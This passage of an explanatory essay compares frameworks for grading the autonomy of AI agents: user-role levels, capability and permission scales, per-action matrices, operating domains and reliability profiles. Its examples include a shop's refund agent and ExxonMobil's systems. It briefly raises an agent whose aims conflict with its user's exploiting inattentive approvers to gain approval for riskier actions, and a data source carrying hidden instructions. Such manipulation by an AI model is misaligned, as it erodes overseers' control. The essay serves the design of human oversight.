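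A further difficulty is that a car's manufacturer decides by design whether a feature needs supervision, whereas the shop decides how much its agent may do unsupervised. If the shop removes the $100 limit and lets the agent approve every refund, the agent becomes more autonomous and the shop gives up control. Under a simple rule that less control means less liability, the shop would then reduce its liability by removing its own safeguard. Interface calls this moral hazard and argues that users should keep a duty of care, both in deciding to deploy an agent and in overseeing it. To apply that duty, a court would have to find out who granted the agent its authority, which it could not determine from the level alone.

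## The case for ranking the user's role or the authority granted

Two of J3016's five questions for assigning a level are about the driver's role, namely whether the driver must supervise and whether the driver must be the fallback. Several proposals for agents keep these questions and drop the driving task. A manager then doesn't have to divide the work into parts before deciding whether someone must check a refund, a software change or a research report. This approach also suits the online shop, which sets its own agent's limits, because the level can record what the shop decided.

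### The user's five roles

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability and its environment. For example, developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues, like J3016, assign levels according to what the developer intended, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a capacity of the agent.

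They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations in the background unsupervised. An agent with many tools that often stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes a similar distinction in its security guidance for agents.

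The level depends on the role that remains for the user. For each role, Feng and colleagues list controls that the agent must have, with example systems as they stood in June 2025:

| Level and user's role | Controls the agent must have | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | The user does the planning, and the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
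| L2: Collaborator | User and agent can pass control back and forth, and share a view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3: Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| L4: Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, Manus |
| L5: Observer | The user has an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

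Feng and colleagues' level names can mislead readers who know an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role. In that scale, as reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 and contributes only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

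### One research request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, so that only the autonomy changes. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate the graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1, the user plans the research and the agent assists. It suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, suggests completions when the user opens a code editor to chart data, and summarises a report if asked. It leaves judgements to the user, such as which data source is more reliable.

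At L2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The user gives the agent the reports to read and summarise, but develops the hypotheses and analyses the data alone. The two work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If it invents references or keeps repeating the same search, the user can take over its part of the work.

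An L3 agent also drafts a plan, but the user can only ask for changes. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent removes the analysis from the plan. It later asks which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may have no way to take control.

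At L4, the user decides beforehand which actions need approval, such as when the agent reaches a login screen. The agent shows the user its plan only to inform them. It chooses the datasets itself and interrupts the user only when it needs a password or a key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

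An L5 agent takes the request and returns a finished report with its own analysis and figures. The user can only read the activity log or switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest possible exceptions for work so complex that human involvement would introduce errors, and for closed environments where the agent's actions have no effect outside.

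The user loses some control with each step up the scale, and by L3 the agent level no longer resembles the driving level with the same number. The user of a Level 3 car must be able to take the wheel, whereas the user of an L3 agent, called a consultant, may only be able to send messages. A Level 5 car must also bring itself to a minimal risk condition when necessary, but Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen after someone uses the off switch on an L5 agent.

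### Allowed autonomy and capability

An organisation that accepts these five roles still has to choose one for each agent. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that Feng and colleagues describe the human roles clearly but give no procedure for assessing an agent's capabilities or the consequences of a given level. The team works at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote its framework to fit the company's existing reviews of AI projects. They start from how companies treat employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval.

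They therefore use two scales, one for the autonomy that the organisation allows and one for the agent's capability.

| Allowed autonomy | What the agent may do | Capability | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "hands on" | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it | C1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning |
| A2: "instructions on" | Recommend; people carry out the actions | C2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions |
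| A3: "eyes on" | Carry out multi-step work under supervision | C3 | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define |
| A4: "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step | C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal |
| A5: "mind off" | Make and execute decisions within policies set in advance | C5 | Monitor, adapt and run an entire operation |

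Reviewers follow a flowchart. They first assess the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so an agent at C4 can have at most A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they consider less autonomy, down to A1. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. The hardest judgement is how much risk is acceptable, and the flowchart does not define this. ExxonMobil uses its existing questionnaires to decide, and Zheng and colleagues advise other organisations to use their own or create some.

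The bottom of the scale is also slightly out of order. An agent at A1 carries out a task when someone calls it, while an agent at A2 only gives advice. A reviewer who moved an agent from A2 to A1 to make it safer could instead give it permission to act. Zheng and colleagues would probably answer that a mistake at A1 affects only one call and that the caller can correct it.

Feng and colleagues would let a weak agent run unattended on simple work, but Zheng and colleagues' ceiling would bar an agent at C2 from running unattended, however harmless its job. The agent could still give advice or carry out a single task when a person calls it.

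Reversibility matters most at A3, where a person must approve an action unless the agent can return to the previous step or the organisation can limit the damage another way. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's change to a source-code repository as reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions. Commands to an industrial chemical process are not reversible. At A4, agents may take irreversible actions without approval, so people have to get the goals and constraints right before the work begins.

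The main example is a system ExxonMobil uses to find and repair gaps in a large data platform, which includes live drilling-sensor readings. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes it to specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and the system then starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is at C3 and usually takes only three or four reasoning steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. The reviewers put the whole system at C4 because together the agents can break down a goal and carry it out.

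ExxonMobil nevertheless authorised only A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing resources. A person therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The reviewers allowed a level as high as A3 because staff can check the output against independent data and undo the repairs. The system also limits how often an agent can repeat a step and keeps a log that nobody can alter. The company could run the same system at A2, with the agents recommending repairs and staff carrying them out, and move between the two levels without reassessing the system's capability.

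These reasons are not entirely consistent, because an error that nobody notices is hard to reverse. ExxonMobil's case for A3 depends heavily on checking the output, so it would be weaker for a system whose results staff could not compare with anything.

The second example is such a system. It helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is at C3, but the company allows it only A2 because no independent data can confirm its conclusions, interpreting them takes engineering experience, and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. At A2, a mistake is a bad recommendation that an engineer may catch.

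The two cases show that a company can apply the method to real systems and reach different answers for stated reasons. They don't show that the chosen levels prevented any harm, since Zheng and colleagues report no error or incident rates. The researchers also leave for future work how much reviewers' judgements vary.

Other authority scales number their levels differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent at A2 to carry out a consequential action after a person's approval or an equivalent external confirmation, whereas ExxonMobil's scale doesn't allow an agent at A2 to carry out such an action at all.

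### A setting for each kind of action

A single level can still be too coarse for an agent with several tools. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, proposes a finer scheme called the Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises for SANS, a security training organisation. The matrix has a row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Within a workflow, each kind of action gets its own level of autonomy.

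Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion might permanently destroy a legitimate message. The security team might let the agent read messages without approval but require a person to approve each deletion.

There are five levels. At Manual, a person does all the work, and at Advisory the AI recommends an action that a person carries out. At Supervised, the AI acts after a person approves. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions, and at Independent a person only audits afterwards. Zeltser regards the step from Supervised to Conditional as the largest increase in authority, because from there on the AI can act without anyone approving each action. The shop might set its agent's levels like this:

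| Kind of action | Effect of a mistake, according to Zeltser | Possible setting for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Leaves data unchanged but may expose it | Independent: the agent looks up orders alone |
| Write | May be recoverable, at a cost | Conditional: it updates ordinary orders, and staff handle disputes |
| Send | Nobody can unsend a message | Supervised: staff approve each email |
| Spend | An agent can use up a budget before anyone notices | Conditional: it issues refunds of up to $100 |
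| Delete | May be permanent | Manual: staff delete records themselves |

One car can likewise have features at several driving levels. The disadvantage is that an insurer who wanted one number for the shop's agent would get five. The five settings are more useful than one number to the staff who work with the agent, because they show which actions to check.

The team can also change the settings. If the phishing agent quarantines messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any that it removed by mistake, so the team can let it handle routine removals alone. Zeltser wants teams to base increases in autonomy on the agent's record and to set an expiration date for every grant. Teams should also review the grant after a major change to the underlying model, because the agent built its record with the previous one.

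*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers that uses a simpler version of the same idea. Operators can choose suggestion, approval or automatic action for each agent and each class of situation. Automatic action covers only reversible actions authorised in advance, and a human dispatcher handles anything irreversible or critical to safety. In the prototype, however, only the settings enforce this rule, so a wrong setting could let an agent take an irreversible action alone. The full design adds a separate layer of safety rules to guard against this.

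### How others have changed the user-role scale

Feng and colleagues' scale has spread quickly, though most who adopt it change or add to it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses the five levels to classify products and separately records which actions need the user's approval.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, reduces the roles to four. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the person approves significant steps, such as a payment, and can take over the agent's work or pause it and request a change. This role combines Feng and colleagues' collaborator and consultant. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount, which is how the shop treats refunds. In the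 fourth, people approve nothing but may audit the agent afterwards.

Merging the middle roles makes the scale easier to apply, because reviewers no longer have to decide whether a user is collaborating or consulting. But it also hides whether the user can take over the work. In a car, the Level 3 fallback depends on the driver being able to do so.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps all five roles but lets the observer intervene. Its L5 is therefore less extreme than the original, in which the observer can only switch the agent off. Safin and Balta work at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria, and wrote for public bodies and other regulated organisations, where rules may require that a person be able to step in.

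### The same level with different harm

Two L4 agents might both ask for approval at critical steps, one while booking meeting rooms and the other while moving a company's money. The second could do far more damage, but the level doesn't reflect that difference. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an L5 agent might reach that threshold while an L4 agent did not, but the risks would be similar if the L4 agent could do the same after one simple approval.

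They answer that autonomy is only one part of the description. Developers can also limit agency by restricting the tools, and the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would apply only to a particular set of tools and a particular environment.

Safin and Balta rate agency on a second scale, separate from autonomy. At the first level, an agent only reasons about material it is given. At the second, it has safe local tools, and at the third, it also has read-only access to outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At the fifth, it can make payments, submit final documents and take other actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can have the same high autonomy as one that files contracts, but much lower agency. Reversibility belongs on the agency scale because a person's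 approval does not make a payment easier to undo.

Feng and colleagues present autonomy and agency as separate choices, but Safin and Balta argue that each limits the other. They reason that people have fewer chances to correct an agent with more autonomy, so it should have less power to cause harm. Their diagram of workable combinations is only a sketch, with no formula. The argument is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to set the limits.

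In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) go further and make the level one input to a risk rating. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to sensitive data and how many people a failure could affect. A single score of 3 makes the agent high-risk whatever its level, so low scores on other dimensions cannot offset a dangerous feature. An L5 agent is also automatically high-risk, while L3 and L4 only raise borderline cases from low to medium.

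Under these rules, the user-role level rarely changes the result because one of the twelve dimensions already measures human supervision. An agent that runs with no real-time oversight scores 3 on that dimension, so almost any L5 agent would be high-risk even without the separate rule. Liu and colleagues use the other dimensions to solve the problem of two agents sharing a level.

### Users without authority and approvers who don't check

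The user-role scale also depends on the user being the right person to rank. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever, human or AI, makes the initial request. In the shop, that is the customer with the cracked kettle, who cannot approve anything. The employee who approves large refunds made no request, and the owner who set the $100 limit may never see the conversation.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (*From Tool to Agent*, 2026) found a similar gap when they interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Clinicians used AI systems for advice and kept the final decision, but bank staff had to explain loan refusals to customers even though an automated system had made the decision. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes they no longer decide. The sample is small, and the systems included scheduling and underwriting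 software as well as more recent AI. Still, the bank staff are hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale, because they neither approve the decision nor merely observe it.

The authority scales handle this problem better. Zheng and colleagues tie the allowed level to the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept, so the worker at the screen is not automatically responsible. That helps only if the organisation also gives its workers the power their role implies. Lee and colleagues recommend that staff who must explain an AI system's decisions receive explanations and alternatives they can pass on to customers.

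Even an approver with real authority may approve everything. The agent would still be at L4, because the level, like a driving level, describes the design rather than how people behave. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem and offer no solution. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually obtain approval for riskier actions.

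Later frameworks offer partial remedies. Zeltser's quarantine reduces the number of approvals, which leaves people more time for irreversible decisions. IMDA recommends reserving approval for significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and auditing the approvers as well as the agent. Organisations should monitor how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Neither figure is conclusive alone, since a low rate of overruling could mean the agent is reliable or nobody is reading. But if the shop's staff approved every refund above $100 within two seconds, the owner would have good reason to think they weren't checking the orders.

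## The case for adopting the operating domain without the levels

A level based on the user's role leaves out the setting in which an agent works, which J3016 covers with the operational design domain (ODD). The case for keeping only the domain is that nobody can judge how dangerous a system is before deciding where it will work, on what and for whom.

### Why risk needs a domain

Khlaaf made this argument for AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits. Models such as GPT-3 mostly produced text and images at the time, but the reasoning applies at least as well to agents.

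The case starts from what safety engineers mean by safety. A requirement describes what a system should do, and a system can meet every requirement and still hurt somebody. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car is required to get into the correct lane for a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer can write that rule only after learning who else uses the road and how fast they may go.

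In this vocabulary, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Both depend on how the system is used. A plausible false sentence from a model is more dangerous in a patient's discharge notes than in an advertising draft, where it is a nuisance. If a developer offers a model for any purpose, its possible uses are unlimited, and so are its hazards. Khlaaf concludes that without a defined operating envelope, assessing the risk of general-purpose models is "intractable". Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle.

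The same reasoning counts against giving a level to a model or a product. Feng and colleagues partly concede this when they tie their proposed autonomy certificates to one set of tools and one environment. Khlaaf doesn't argue against levels, though. The paper takes the ODD from a testing framework by the US road-safety agency and doesn't rely on the levels, so it fairly illustrates what a risk assessment can do with a domain alone.

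### Khlaaf's domain for AI

Road types and weather do little to describe a language model's surroundings, so Khlaaf wrote a new taxonomy with five categories, which organisations can extend.

| Category | Examples | What it tells an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health, finance, law, journalism, critical infrastructure | How high the stakes are; each intended use needs its own assessment |
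| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the model uses, data labellers, humans in the loop | Who acts on the system and whom it affects |
| Vector | Sensors, training data, input data, source code, interfaces, monitoring | Where a fault or an attack can enter, and how far it can spread |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race, migration status | Which groups the system may harm more than others |
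| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff, physical property | What the organisation could lose |

Some of these categories describe conditions that a system can operate inside or outside. For example, a classifier trained on pale skin is outside the conditions it was built for when a doctor uses it on dark skin. The assets, however, list what a failure could damage, and a system cannot be inside or outside them. A car's ODD contains only operating conditions. Khlaaf's version is therefore better suited to finding hazards than to serving as a limit that software could monitor.

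To find hazards, assessors choose an application and the part of the system to examine, such as its design or code. They then go through every category and subcategory, ask what could go wrong where these interact, and record each hazard in a table. One column below condenses one of Khlaaf's entries, and the other applies the same fields to the shop.

| Field | Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier | A possible entry for the shop |
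|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data under-represents some groups | The agent repeats a refund request that it has no confirmation for |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | The payment service stops responding |
| Application | Human health | Commerce |
| Users | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | Interface to the payment service |
| Protected characteristic | Race | None |
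| Assets | Data | Money |
| Possible effect | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer | The shop pays for the same kettle several times |
| Risk | 2B | Severity 4, frequency unknown |

The number in the last row is the severity, on a scale that Khlaaf adapted from a US military standard and earlier work on code-writing models. Category 1, catastrophic, includes death and permanent total disability. Category 2, critical, includes discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm, and serious errors that affect many people. Category 3 covers injuries or serious errors that affect a few people, and category 4 covers those with no long-term harm. The letter is the frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), so 2B means critical harm is probable. Assessors then propose mitigations, which become safety requirements, and rate the hazard again. They repeat these steps until no unacceptable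 risk remains.

The letters that rate likelihood are the weak part of the method. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical component fails, but software failures come from the design and do not occur at random. With a trained model, Khlaaf adds, the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. The paper therefore leaves the estimation of likelihood to future work. Fixing the domain at least makes an estimate possible, because the shop could count how often its payment service times out and record what the agent does next, which nobody could do for a language model in general.

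### The domain as one of four axes

A bank's regulator or customer would need more than the bank's own count. They also have little official US guidance to rely on, because in April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each deployed agent. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and the project belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

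For a deployment D, the scope of the record is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is an autonomy tier from T0 to T4. O is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action that the institution permits and prohibits, chosen from a list of twelve that runs from reading a record to creating further agents. C is the set of controls around the agent, such as approval gates, spending caps and rollback. The complete Profile adds the evidence, the pass-or-fail conditions, the period and circumstances in which the claim holds, and the issuer's identity. Hsu and colleagues treat the domain as only one of four axes because an agent can take many more kinds of action than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points.

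One of their examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. Its domain covers structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid reporting rules) and the rapid movement of funds. The agent may read case files, analyse transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome. It may not close a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. It is at T2, so an analyst approves every outcome. The claim does not cover terrorist financing, sanctions evasion or other jurisdictions, and it lapses after a month or after any material change to the model, tools, controls or kinds of alert.

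Each part of such a claim can turn out to be false. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps running after leaving its domain, and the action claim fails if its permissions allow something outside A⁺. The tier claim can fail if the approval log shows that analysts accept everything by reflex, in which case Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3, whatever its settings require. The level would stay the same under J3016 or under Feng and colleagues' scheme.

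The institution can support a Profile with its own documents, its own tests, or tests by an independent assessor. The overall grade is the grade of the weakest axis, so a bank cannot use an independent check of the agent's permissions to hide an untested domain.

Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases for the domain axis, including mortgage origination, insurance claims, wire repair and software development. Each use case also varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction, so institutions have to define every domain separately and can standardize only the form of the description.

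Hsu and colleagues' treatment of agent-building platforms supports Khlaaf's argument. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform. Such a platform's domain is open by design, so they conclude that a single ordinary Profile would be too broad to constrain anything. They propose a baseline Profile that sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. It would attest only to containment, not to how well a particular agent does its work.

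The Profiles are still a proposal, and the September 2026 text is a working draft. The next step is to compile Profiles for real deployments. An early test will be whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

### The domain as a condition for other guarantees

Hsu and colleagues use the domain to set the scope of a claim and its tests. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) would also have the system check the domain during every run. It defines the ODD as W_ODD, a certified subset of W, the set of all world states an agent could reach. The subset's physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions, such as building layout, visibility and time of day, follow existing standards. The paper adds governance and social norms, because a robot may be able to cross a hospital corridor at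 an hour when the hospital forbids it.

The architecture has three layers, each with an assumption and a guarantee that together form its contract. The user layer compares the agent's plan with the user's intentions, the rules and ethical limits before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks whether the current world is inside W_ODD. The functional layer controls the action as it happens. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption for the layer below, so if the world leaves W_ODD, the functional layer's guarantee no longer holds, even if the controller works perfectly.

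One example is a care-home robot that runs on a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents and bring water to any who need it. The user layer would reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use the dim corridor to Room 12 at reduced speed. When a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer stops the robot. The functional layer's guarantee against collisions depends on the robot being inside the operating domain and below the speed limit.

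The guarantees are probabilities. If p_U, p_O and p_F are the chances that the user, operational and functional layers each keep their guarantee, then

Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

whenever the right-hand side is positive, even if the failures are related. Three layers that each hold 99% of the time give at least 97%, while three at 90% give only 70%. The exact figure is

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

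where p_O|U is the chance that the operational layer keeps its guarantee when the user layer has done so, and p_F|OU is the chance that the functional layer does when both others have.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single filter cannot replace the three layers, because the information it would need arrives at different times. Two runs of the same plan can take place in different conditions, one inside the domain and one outside, and a filter that reads only the plan cannot tell them apart. This also applies to software, since the shop's agent cannot learn from a customer's message whether the payment service is working. The functional layer is harder to transfer because its methods limit speed and force and correct a movement in progress, and a refund involves no comparable movement.

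The architecture also changes how a level relates to a domain. The operational layer sets what Bensalem and colleagues call an autonomy envelope,

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

where L is the autonomy level, Π the permitted actions and tools, and H the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. All three depend on ŵ, the system's current estimate of the state of the world. A car maker fixes a feature's driving level at the design stage, but this agent's level could fall in the middle of a task because the lights went out.

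Bensalem and colleagues have not tested the architecture; theirs is a position paper with illustrative numbers. They acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, because standard methods assume independent observations and each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. An operator who replaced the model would also have to estimate the probabilities again. For now, Bensalem and colleagues regard the formulas as a target for certification.

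### The level as a summary

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) comes closest to doing without levels. It is a method for deciding whether and how an organisation should deploy an agent. Its central record is the Agent Operating Envelope, a written, non-mathematical specification. The envelope lists the actions the organisation permits and prohibits, the approvals it requires, and the accounts, data, tools and counterparties the agent can reach. It also limits resources and duration, and sets the conditions for escalating a case or revoking the agent's authority.

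A separate scale, the Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL), summarises the envelope as a number from 0 to 4. At level 0 the agent presents information, at 1 it recommends, and at 2 it acts with a person's approval of each consequential action. At 3 it carries out a defined class of such actions without individual approval, and at 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. Cuneo and colleagues state that RAIL does not measure capability, maturity or risk, and that the envelope "remains authoritative", so the organisation would follow the envelope if the two conflicted.

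They illustrate this with a fictional bank whose assistant can explain a customer's electricity bill and help pay it. The assistant may read the authorised accounts and prepare a payment without asking, but the customer approves each payment in the bank's own interface, which puts the assistant at RAIL 2. The approval covers one payee, amount, currency and date, and the bank's systems reject the payment if any of these changes afterwards. If the connection fails after the bank has committed a payment, the system has to check what happened before anyone sends another. The same rule would stop the shop's agent from refunding a kettle four times.

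Suppose the bank now wants the assistant to read bills from a new supplier. The new source could carry hidden instructions or expose customers' data, so it stays outside the envelope until the bank has tested it. The assistant is at RAIL 2 both before and after the source is added, so anyone who monitored only the level would miss the change.

Cuneo and colleagues say they have not validated AI-GRACE empirically. In their exercise, the fictional bank does not get permission to launch its assistant, because most of the necessary tests and controls do not exist yet.

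### Operational domains in aviation

Outside the car industry, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the operational design domain (ODD) in its guidance on machine learning, a series of concept papers that includes *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024). Stefani (2026), who works on aircraft collision avoidance, explains that applicants seeking certification for a machine-learning component must demonstrate the "completeness" of its ODD. A car maker that follows J3016 has to define an ODD but doesn't have to prove anything about it.

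Aviation engineers have also changed what a domain contains. Developers of self-driving cars usually build an ODD from scenarios, such as a motorway in rain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) defines it by the parameters of the data that the component can receive. For a collision-avoidance model, these might include the distance and closing speed of another aircraft. This suits components with a fixed set of measurable inputs. A customer's email has no obvious parameters of this kind, so it is much harder to write a domain for the shop's agent, let alone enforce one.

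Even in aviation, applicants have to work out much of the method themselves. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the machine-learning component inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into requirements for the component. Defining the two domains and tracing one to the other is still a key difficulty.

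The rules are not final either. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. Public comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had yet to publish its responses when it met developers in Cologne that September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

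EASA uses both an operating domain and levels, so its example supports adopting the domain but not dropping the levels. At EASA's Level 2, an AI system makes decisions automatically under human oversight. The June 2026 concept paper added Level 3, "advanced automation", and AVweb quotes the agency as expecting new operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

### Who supervises inside the domain

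A good reason to keep some record of the human role is that an ODD in J3016's sense does not specify who supervises the system. Tellis's three versions of a traffic-jam feature could share one ODD, although each gives the driver a different role. Two shops could likewise limit their agents to domestic refunds of up to $100, while staff review every refund in one shop and none in the other. SAE International holds that, for most features, a level is incomplete without a domain. By the same reasoning, a domain is incomplete unless it comes with a statement of who supervises.

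Defenders of the domain can reply that supervision belongs in the domain's specification and does not need a numbered level. Khlaaf's category of users and agents already includes nine roles for a human in the loop, such as correcting errors or bearing responsibility. Khlaaf added them because vague references to human oversight had been hiding risks. But choosing a role from that list doesn't specify when the person must act, or what happens if nobody does.

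Cuneo and colleagues give a better answer, since their envelope records which actions need approval and when the agent must escalate. A reader can work out the level from such an envelope, so dropping the level loses only a convenient label. An organisation that had only "RAIL 2" could not reconstruct the envelope and would not know what it had authorised. This is the best argument for treating the domain as the more important half.

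The reply widens the domain to include the division of work, which J3016 keeps separate by design. The resulting operating envelope resembles J3016's usage specification with the level written out in words. Hsu and colleagues prefer to keep the tier and the domain separate so that an institution can test each one. This helps when supervision decays. If the shop's staff stopped reading the refunds they approved, the wording of an envelope that required their approval would not change, but the approval log would be evidence against the shop's claim to be at T2.

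## The case against autonomy levels

Hsu and colleagues keep an autonomy tier as one entry in a longer record, but other researchers would drop it. They argue that a single scale of levels misdescribes automation even in drones and cars, so applying one to AI agents would repeat the mistake. The argument is older than J3016 and grew out of a scale for underwater robots.

### From ten levels to four functions

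Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. They described ten ways to share a decision between an operator and a computer. People usually quote the list as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. In simpler words, it runs:

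| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
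| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The numbered levels do not all differ in the same way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer does to choose an action, and Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the person must do to stop it. The computer does the same work at Levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in the information that reaches the person.

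The ten levels also cover only the choice of an action. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers give each function its own degree of automation, from low to high. They then check how the design would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills, how reliable the automation is, and what harm its errors would cause.

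For a $150 refund, the online shop's agent finds the order and works out what the customer is owed without help. Refunds above $100 need approval, so the agent can only propose this one, but once a member of staff agrees, it makes the payment by itself. Three functions are highly automated and the fourth, deciding to refund, is not, so a single autonomy level would leave out either the automation or the approval.

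The debate continued after the scale was split. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a journal issue in which human-factors researchers responded to a critical review by David Kaber. Sheridan, who had helped found the field, doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could ever become a science. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, causing predictions to diverge from real-life observations. That criticism also applies to the four-function model.

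### The US military's advice

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of the "levels of autonomy" studies that the Department of Defense had funded. It concluded that the department should abandon the levels. The task force wanted the armed forces to use more automation, so its objection did not come from distrust of machines.

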